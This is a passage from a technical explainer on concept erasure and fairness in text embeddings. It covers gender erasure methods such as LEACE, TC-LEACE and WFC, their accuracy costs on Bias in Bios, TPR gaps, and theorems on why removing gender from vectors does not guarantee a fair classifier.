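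LEOPARD with 50 dimensions has the same problem. Its gender accuracy is 54.1%, but its demographic parity sum is 0.29. These methods make gender hard for a probe to extract, but they don't achieve independence from gender.

Simai and colleagues checked the autoencoder with three other kinds of classifier, whose accuracy on gender ranged from 54.3% to 56.8%. They also tested directly for dependence, though only on tweets labelled by dialect. The test never detected dependence between the edited vectors and dialect in samples of 1,000 tweets, but with samples of 5,000 it did so in 10 of 20 for one task and 13 of 20 for the other. The remaining dependence is small, but it would probably be detectable in a dataset the size of Bias in Bios.

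### Is the cost unavoidable?

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because gender and occupation are correlated. Suppose a vector contains a single number that measures nursing vocabulary, and the top 20% of women and the top 5% of men on this measure are nurses. A head that also has access to gender can classify everyone correctly. After a MUtE-style edit, a woman and a man at the 90th percentile of their own groups have the same vector, but she is a nurse and he isn't, so the head must misclassify one of them. The same is true of every such pair between the 80th and 95th percentiles, so with equally many women and men, the head will misclassify at least 7.5% of people.

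The edit in this example is perfect by the 2025 paper's standard, since x′ and gender together determine the original vector. An edit can therefore preserve as much information as possible and still reduce accuracy. The head has to predict the occupation from x′ alone, and some of the evidence for the occupation was tied to gender.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on accuracy for Bias in Bios. If x′ is independent of gender, the head must predict each occupation for the same share of women as of men. The true shares differ by a total of about 0.45 across the 28 occupations. Predicting equal shares therefore requires errors on at least half that amount, 22.5%, of one group, or a corresponding mixture of errors in both. Women are the smaller group, at about 46% of the biographies, so total errors are lowest when they all fall on women. Those errors make up about 10% of all predictions,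 so no head can exceed 90% accuracy after perfect erasure, regardless of the encoder.

The limit is above the 80% that the head reached on unedited BERT vectors, so it doesn't explain why accuracy fell to 51% or 56% with some methods. It also doesn't show that BERT could keep its 80%. An ideal edit of these vectors would probably lose some accuracy. Based on the autoencoder's result, that loss would be at most about six points for a gender accuracy of 56%.

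Akbari and colleagues go further and attribute the loss of occupation accuracy mainly to the encoder. When they used occupation labels during erasure, vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a text-generating model much larger than BERT, lost only a little occupation accuracy by the time gender prediction fell to chance. The biographies were the same, so the link between gender and occupation in the data had not changed. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a model has learned and isn't necessarily inherent in the world.

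The difference between DeepSeek and BERT may not be due to better-organised information in DeepSeek's vectors, because those vectors have 4,096 numbers instead of 768, and Akbari and colleagues used mean pooling for them but the [CLS] vector for BERT. DeepSeek's advantage also seems to depend on the method. With the autoencoder, which uses no occupation labels, accuracy on DeepSeek vectors fell by 8.5 points, from 84.8% to 76.3%, at a gender accuracy of about 57%. The loss for BERT was slightly smaller.

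Correlation in the data clearly does matter. Akbari and colleagues showed this with tweets, using sentiment as the task and the author's dialect, labelled as race, as the protected attribute. They varied the share of happy tweets that were in African American English, with the opposite share among sad tweets:

| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after erasure |
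|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The "after" column is for vectors from which a probe could predict dialect with 55% accuracy. With no correlation between dialect and sentiment, erasure lowered sentiment performance by less than one point. At 80%, it lowered performance by almost 15 points. Akbari and colleagues explain the larger drop as a sampling problem, since a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how strongly the attribute and the vectors are related. A simpler explanation also fits. When dialect predicts sentiment in the data used for erasure, removing every sign of dialect also means removing signs of sentiment.

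Simai and colleagues prove that the autoencoder preserves everything except gender if it achieves perfect reconstruction and independence, provided that all the other content is independent of gender to begin with. Occupations in Bias in Bios violate that condition. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is idealised, and they used artificial data to test what happens when it fails. The data had three hidden quantities, one of which was correlated with the attribute being erased. Erasure still reduced a probe's performance to chance at every level of correlation. The two unrelated quantities remained almost fully recoverable, while the correlated one became gradually harder to recover as the correlation increased. This suggests that, for biographies, the autoencoder loses occupational information roughly in proportion to its overlap with gender.

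### TPR gaps after erasure

Nonlinear erasure also narrows the TPR gaps:

| Edit | RMS gap before | RMS gap after | Occupation accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGBP | 0.156 | 0.099 | 78.8% |
| LEOPARD, 350 dimensions | 0.156 | 0.104 | 72.7% |
| LEOPARD, 250 dimensions | 0.156 | 0.106 | 70.1% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 0.156 | 0.082 | 54.1% |
| FaRM | 0.156 | 0.073 | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 0.156 | 0.065 | 51.4% |
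| MUtE | 0.164 | 0.091 | 70.2% |
| Obliviator | 0.157 | 0.046 | not reported |

The smallest gaps tend to come with low accuracy, which can account for part of the improvement. A head that labels everyone a professor has a gap of zero in every occupation, because it recognises all the professors and nobody else. FaRM reduced accuracy from 79.5% to 55.6%. If every recognition rate had fallen in that proportion, the gap would have shrunk from 0.156 to 0.109 with no change in how women fare relative to men. That accounts for more than half of FaRM's improvement. For LEOPARD with 350 dimensions, the same calculation gives 0.143, so most of its reduction to 0.104 is not explained by lower accuracy. Obliviator's gap of 0.046 is hard to judge without knowing its accuracy.

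LEOPARD also changed which occupations have gaps. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.84 to 0.27 with 350 dimensions and to 0.13 with 250, while the typical gap was about the same size in both settings. The remaining gaps therefore have little to do with an occupation's gender balance.

IGBP has the best combination of gap and accuracy in the table, even though it leaves far more gender information in the vectors than the other methods whose leakage is known. Saillenfest obtained a similar result without erasing anything from the vectors that the head uses. MUtE can convert a woman's vector into the one a man of the same rank would have, and vice versa. Saillenfest trained a head on 50,000 original vectors and 50,000 copies converted this way, then tested it on unedited vectors. The gap fell from 0.171 to 0.105, while occupation accuracy fell only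 from 78.3% to 76.1%.

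## Does erasing gender from the vector make the downstream classifier fair?

Erasing gender from the vector doesn't guarantee a fair classifier, and it can replace a gap that favours men with one that favours women. Concept erasure makes the vectors for women and men look alike across the whole dataset, whereas the true positive rate (TPR) gap compares women and men within the same occupation. When occupations differ in their share of women, removing the overall difference can conflict with closing the gap within each occupation.

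### Equal averages overall, unequal averages within each occupation

Take equal numbers of women and men, all of them nurses or surgeons. Among the women, 80% are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and among the men it is the reverse. After erasure, one number in the vector has these averages:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Men | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The women's overall average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.8, and the men's is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The averages match, so this number is linearly guarded. Yet within each occupation, the women average 0.6 higher than the men. The TPR for surgeons counts only actual surgeons, so a head that labels everyone above some cut-off a surgeon will correctly label a larger share of the female surgeons than of the male ones.

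LEACE can produce this pattern from vectors that allow a fair decision. Suppose each original vector had two numbers. The first was an occupation score that averaged 0 for nurses and 1 for surgeons, whatever their gender, and the second was 1 for women and 0 for men. The average vector was (0.2, 1) for women and (0.8, 0) for men. LEACE makes these averages equal by removing their difference, (−0.6, 1). This erases the second number, but it also raises women's occupation scores by 0.6 relative to men's. The result matches the table above, apart from a constant.

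If the occupation score has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, the most accurate head gives these results:

| Input to the head | Female surgeons recognised | Male surgeons recognised | TPR gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both original numbers | 62% | 95% | −0.33 | 89% |
| Vector after LEACE | 95% | 66% | +0.29 | 71% |
| Original occupation score only | 84% | 84% | 0 | 84% |

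Given both original numbers, the head uses gender as a cue and misses many female surgeons. After LEACE, it misses many male surgeons. The fair option is to give the head only the original occupation score, even though a linear probe could predict gender from it because its average differs between women and men.

The example is deliberately extreme. On frozen BERT, LEACE narrowed the gaps in true positive rate (TPR) between women and men. Women still tended to have the higher TPR in occupations with more women, so the edit didn't reverse the usual pattern.

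### What the occupation reveals and what the vector adds

He and colleagues distinguish two ways of inferring a protected attribute. In imputation, someone who knows that a person is a nurse guesses that she is a woman without seeing her vector. Conditional leakage is what the vector reveals about her gender beyond what her occupation already suggests.

They measure both with AUROC. For gender, this is the probability that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher "woman" score than a randomly chosen man, and 0.5 is chance. For a two-valued label, imputation alone gives

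AUROC = 1/2 + |β|/2

where β is the difference between the shares of women and men who have the label. In the example, β is −0.6 for surgeons, so occupation alone gives an AUROC of 0.8. To measure conditional leakage, one compares only people with the same label.

To prove that overall and within-label guardedness conflict, He and colleagues split the covariance between the edited vector x′ and gender into two parts:

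Cov(x′, Z) = E[ Cov(x′, Z | Y) ] + Cov( E[x′ | Y], E[Z | Y] )

The first part is the average covariance within occupations, and the second comes from differences between occupations. With two occupations, the second part is nonzero whenever they differ in both their average vector and their share of women. Overall guardedness makes the total zero, so the first part must then cancel the second, and the average vectors of women and men must differ within at least one occupation. In the example, with Z equal to 1 for women and 0 for men, the two parts are +0.096 and −0.096.

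Stronger erasure doesn't avoid the conflict. If x′ is independent of gender, any score computed from x′ that helps distinguish the two occupations must still depend on gender within at least one of them. SPLINCE has the same problem because it deliberately preserves the linear task signal. The proof covers tasks with two labels, so with 28 occupations, a head might still distinguish two occupations without conflict if they have the same share of women.

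### TC-LEACE

TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) is designed to achieve guardedness within each task label instead. It calculates the covariance between the vector and the attribute separately for each task label, then removes those covariances with LEACE's formula. Fitting the edit requires task and attribute labels, but applying it to a new person's vector requires neither. With two task labels, it deletes at most two dimensions. In the nurse and surgeon example, it would leave the occupation score unchanged and replace the gender number with a value predicted from that score.

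The results for TC-LEACE all come from image embeddings. The main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand and a frozen medical image encoder. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the protected attribute was whether the image showed a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. Collapsed lungs and chest tubes were strongly associated (β ≈ 0.77).

| AUROC for | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
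|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss that LEACE caused in the linear classifier, and the two methods had about the same conditional leakage. This leakage remained high with both because neither protects against the neural networks that He and colleagues included among their probes.

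LEACE also reversed which group had the advantage, as in the surgeon example. Before the edit, the linear classifier distinguished collapsed lungs from images with neither condition better when there was a tube (AUROC 0.949) than when there wasn't (0.886). After LEACE, the AUROC was 0.614 with a tube and 0.808 without. With TC-LEACE, it was 0.887 with a tube and 0.854 without.

The second experiment used photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes and four general-purpose encoders. TC-LEACE preserved the task better than LEACE only when the two attributes were strongly associated, and it did slightly worse when they were weakly associated. The average improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The closest evidence for BERT comes from the within-occupation variant of INLP, which narrowed the TPR gaps more than LEACE did.

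### Can the head's decisions reveal erased gender?

Even when a linear classifier cannot predict gender from a vector, a linear head using that vector can still make decisions that reveal gender. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that whether this can happen depends on how many labels the head can output. The analysis covers log-linear models, which are linear classifiers that convert scores into probabilities, such as logistic regression.

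Gender is guarded in a vector when no linear classifier can predict it from the vector better than a constant guess. A linear head with two labels then can't reveal gender through its output. Suppose the head outputs "surgeon" when w·x + b is positive, and someone guesses gender from that output. The two steps together form a linear gender classifier, so the guess can't beat a constant one. For technical reasons, the proof only covers classifiers restricted to two possible probability values.

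Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that if women and men are equally numerous and no linear classifier predicts gender with more than 50% + ε accuracy, the demographic parity sum of a two-label linear head is at most 4ε. In the surgeon example after LEACE, a linear classifier can still predict gender with 53.5% accuracy, because the vectors for women and men have the same average but different distributions. The limit is therefore 0.14, and the head reaches it by labelling 46% of the women and 54% of the men as surgeons. This is close to demographic parity, but the TPR gap is still 0.29, so the guarantee does little to limit the TPR gap.

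With more than two labels, even the guarantee about revealing gender fails, because choosing the highest of several linear scores is a nonlinear step. If equal groups of women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and equal groups of men are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both genders average (0, 0), and logistic regression can't predict gender better than a constant guess. But a head with four labels can use the four points as its weight vectors. A woman at (1, 1) then scores 2 for the label with weights (1, 1) and 0, 0 and −2 for the others, so she gets the (1, 1) label. Every other group likewise gets its own label, so each label contains only women or only men.

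Ravfogel and colleagues used RLACE to erase linear gender information from the [CLS] vectors of frozen BERT. For 15 random pairs of occupations, the predictions of an ordinary two-label head then revealed much less about gender than the original vectors did. But when they trained heads with more labels specifically to reveal gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. Those labels weren't occupations, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary head with 28 occupations would reveal.

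### The cost of equal prediction rates

Demographic parity has a minimum cost in accuracy when an occupation's share differs between women and men. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that a two-label classifier that satisfies it must obey

error rate(women) + error rate(men) ≥ |P(Y = 1 | woman) − P(Y = 1 | man)|

Suppose the head in the example labels the same share p of each gender as surgeons. Since 20% of the women and 80% of the men are surgeons, it must be wrong about at least |p − 0.2| of the women and |p − 0.8| of the men. These error rates add up to at least 60%, so at least one of them is 30% or more. This holds for any encoder and any edit. The same argument with 28 occupations gives the 90% limit on accuracy after perfect erasure on Bias in Bios.

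When parity is only approximate, the minimum sum of the error rates falls by the remaining difference in prediction rates. In the example, that difference is 0.07 after LEACE, so the minimum is 0.53. The head's actual error rates add up to 0.57, so most of its drop in accuracy results from near-parity, not from a defect in LEACE.

The theorem gives both groups equal weight, but overall accuracy weights them by size, so it can be high even when the errors fall mostly on the smaller group. If women were only 10% of the people in the example, a head could label 80% of each gender as surgeons, be right about every man and wrong about 60% of the women, and still have an overall accuracy of 94%.

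The theorem also counts every disagreement with the labels as an error. When the labels are unfair, as in the altered admissions scores Isley and colleagues used, some disagreement is desirable.

### One vector for several tasks

Erasure is attractive partly because an organisation could edit its stored vectors once and use them for many tasks. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, show that no such vector can guarantee fairness for every use. They focus on equalised odds, which requires women and men to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. (The latter is the share of people without a label who wrongly receive it.)

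Their main theorem considers two different tasks on the same population, where women and men have different success rates on at least one. No vector can both allow perfect accuracy on each task and ensure that every classifier built on it satisfies equalised odds for each task.

For example, suppose that half the women and half the men in each occupation are senior, and that a classifier can predict both occupation and seniority perfectly from the vector. Someone could then use the surgeon classifier to decide who counts as senior. It would select 20% of the senior women and 80% of the senior men.

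The theorem sets a strict standard because it covers malicious users as well as honest ones. An honest employer who wanted to predict seniority would train a head on seniority labels, and a perfectly accurate head has no TPR gap. So the theorem rules out certifying a vector as safe for every purpose, but a head trained for a particular task can still be fair.

Demographic parity can also fail when the population changes. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same label, there is some population in which its prediction rates differ sharply between the groups. For instance, a vacancy might attract women with surgical experience and men without it.

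They also prove that removing the same feature can make an accurate classifier fairer or less fair, depending on the classifier's other features, even when the removed feature is unrelated to group membership. The effect of deleting one gender direction therefore depends on what else the vector contains.

### When erasure is enough

Complete erasure guarantees demographic parity. Elazar and Goldberg state that in their setting, where the data are balanced for both the task and the protected attribute, a guarded classifier also satisfies equality of opportunity and equalised odds.

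Balance alone doesn't quite secure those two criteria. If half the women and half the men have the label, equal prediction rates imply only that

TPR(women) + FPR(women) = TPR(men) + FPR(men)

where FPR is the false positive rate. A TPR gap can therefore remain if an opposite gap in false positives offsets it.

He and colleagues give an extreme example. Let occupation and gender be independent, with each combination equally common, and let x′ be 1 for male surgeons and female nurses and 0 for everyone else. Nobody can predict gender from x′ alone. But a head that labels only people with x′ = 1 as surgeons identifies every male surgeon and no female ones. It is right about all the men and wrong about all the women, which is no better than guessing overall, so ordinary training would not favour it.

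If the head is equally accurate for women and men, TPR minus FPR is also the same for both, and the gap disappears. Zhao and Gordon prove that representations independent of the attribute bring the groups' error rates close together when the best decision rules for the groups are similar. Complete erasure on balanced data can then make the classifier fair in the sense of equal TPRs.

Without balance, the TPR gap is zero for every head if x′ is independent of gender within each occupation. TC-LEACE enforces only the linear part of this condition. Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial experiments also showed that zero leakage is hard to achieve in practice.

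### Does less leakage go with smaller gaps?

In practice, methods reduce leakage without eliminating it, so whether less leakage predicts smaller gaps has to be tested. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) did this on Bias in Bios in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*. They used eight different methods to train a small network on the [CLS] vectors of frozen BERT, then trained a separate neural network to predict gender from the small network's last hidden layer. Leakage here refers to that layer, not to the [CLS] vector.

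| Method | How it works | Leakage | RMS gap | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No debiasing | 98.0% | 0.149 | 82.3% |
| INLP | Deletes linear gender directions | 97.6% | 0.114 | 82.3% |
| Adversarial training | Trains against three gender classifiers | 88.6% | 0.094 | 81.9% |
| FairBatch | Adjusts how often training samples each group | 98.0% | 0.105 | 82.2% |
| EO-GLB | Adjusts the weight of each group's errors | 97.2% | 0.116 | 81.7% |
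| Gate | Gives the network gender and balances training | 100.0% | 0.096 | 83.7% |
| Contrastive, overall | Mixes women's and men's vectors | 76.3% | 0.157 | 82.1% |
| Contrastive, within occupations | Mixes them within each occupation | 84.9% | 0.148 | 81.8% |

The method with the least leakage had the largest gap. Gate, which gives the network each person's gender, had the highest accuracy and one of the smallest gaps. Across the methods, the correlation between low leakage and small gaps was −0.222. It was 0.072 on a second dataset of tweets labelled by sentiment and dialect.

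The correlations are weak evidence because they are based on only five groups of methods. Shen and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each group's results and drew 20,000 points from each curve, but this doesn't add any groups. None of the methods brought leakage on the biographies below 76%, so the comparison doesn't cover near-complete erasure. Individual cases such as Gate are more informative because they show directly that a small gap doesn't require low leakage.

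Conditional leakage might predict the gaps better, but Shen and colleagues measured only overall leakage. When they mixed women's and men's vectors within occupations, the gap barely changed. They suspect that contrastive training struggles on a task with 28 labels.

Orgad and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since leakage accounted for 45% of the variation in gaps among their retrained heads. But they trained those heads in the ordinary way on the original data, whereas several methods in the table change how the head learns. Leakage plausibly matters most when nothing else limits the head's use of gender.

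Related work has also found a loose connection between bias inside language models and downstream fairness. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared measures of the two across 19 models and found that they don't necessarily correlate. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that stereotyped associations in a model can be independent of unequal performance. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, found that the ranking of debiasing methods depends strongly on the data, so results on standard datasets may not hold elsewhere.

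### Constraining the head instead of the vector

To get a small TPR gap, one can leave gender in the vector and train the head not to misuse it, as FairBatch, EO-GLB and Gate do. Gate works because a head with access to gender can correct for it as well as use it as a shortcut for predicting the label, and balanced training makes that shortcut less useful.

*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear test of this explanation, using vectors from a newer embedding model built on Mistral-7B. Ordinary training gave an RMS gap of 0.139. Giving the network gender without balanced training raised the gap to 0.165, and adding balanced training lowered it to 0.073. Leakage was about 100% in both cases.

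Their own method, Wasserstein Fair Classification (WFC), penalises the head for relying on gender and doesn't need gender labels for the task data. It keeps the text encoder frozen and works as follows:

1. A small network learns to predict gender from the encoder's vectors, and its weights then stay fixed.
2. A second small network, the head, learns to predict occupation from the same vectors.
3. For each person, the training program takes the hidden layer of the head, h, and that of the gender network, g. It also makes mismatched pairs by combining one person's h with another person's g.
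4. A third network, the critic, learns to score the true pairs differently from the mismatched ones. If h and g are independent, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution, and the critic can't separate them.
5. The head adjusts its weights to predict occupation while reducing the difference that the critic finds.

The head minimises

L = L(occupation) + λ · W₁( p(h, g), p(h)·p(g) )

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper calls this weight β.)

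With the [CLS] vectors of frozen BERT, WFC lowered the RMS gap from 0.149 to 0.110, while occupation accuracy stayed at about 82%. Leakage from the head's hidden layer fell only from 98.0% to 96.5%. Increasing the penalty reduced leakage much further but didn't narrow the gap:

| Penalty λ | Leakage | RMS gap | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 0.128 | 82.8% |
| 1 | 96.7% | 0.110 | 82.4% |
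| 5 | 91.8% | 0.111 | 81.8% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 0.114 | 81.6% |
| 100 | 77.7% | 0.121 | 81.2% |

This comparison is cleaner than the one between eight methods because only the strength of the penalty changes. The gap was smallest when almost all the leakage remained. One possible reason is overcorrection. In the surgeon example, the TPR gap passes through zero as the edit equalises the averages, going from −0.33 to +0.29. But the RMS doesn't show the direction of each gap, so these results can't confirm that explanation.

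The gender network needs few labels, and they can come from texts other than the biographies. Leteno and colleagues trained it separately on 1% of the biographies, on 8,640 artificial sentences written for sentiment analysis, and on 2,700 machine-generated descriptions of people. Each time, it predicted gender in the biographies with at least 98% accuracy, and the head's gap was 0.110 or 0.111.

Deleting gendered words from the machine-generated descriptions made transfer harder. The gender network's accuracy on biographies then averaged 75.3% and varied widely between runs, and the gap rose to 0.132. Adding a penalty that made the hidden vectors of the two kinds of text more similar restored the accuracy to 98.0% and lowered the gap to 0.113.

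When gender labels are available, some methods balance accuracy and fairness better than WFC. Leteno and colleagues report that WFC has the best balance among methods that don't fine-tune BERT, but they list several of Shen and colleagues' results as fine-tuned. Shen and colleagues state that they used BERT without fine-tuning. If so, adversarial training, FairBatch and Gate all achieved a better balance than WFC on the same frozen vectors.
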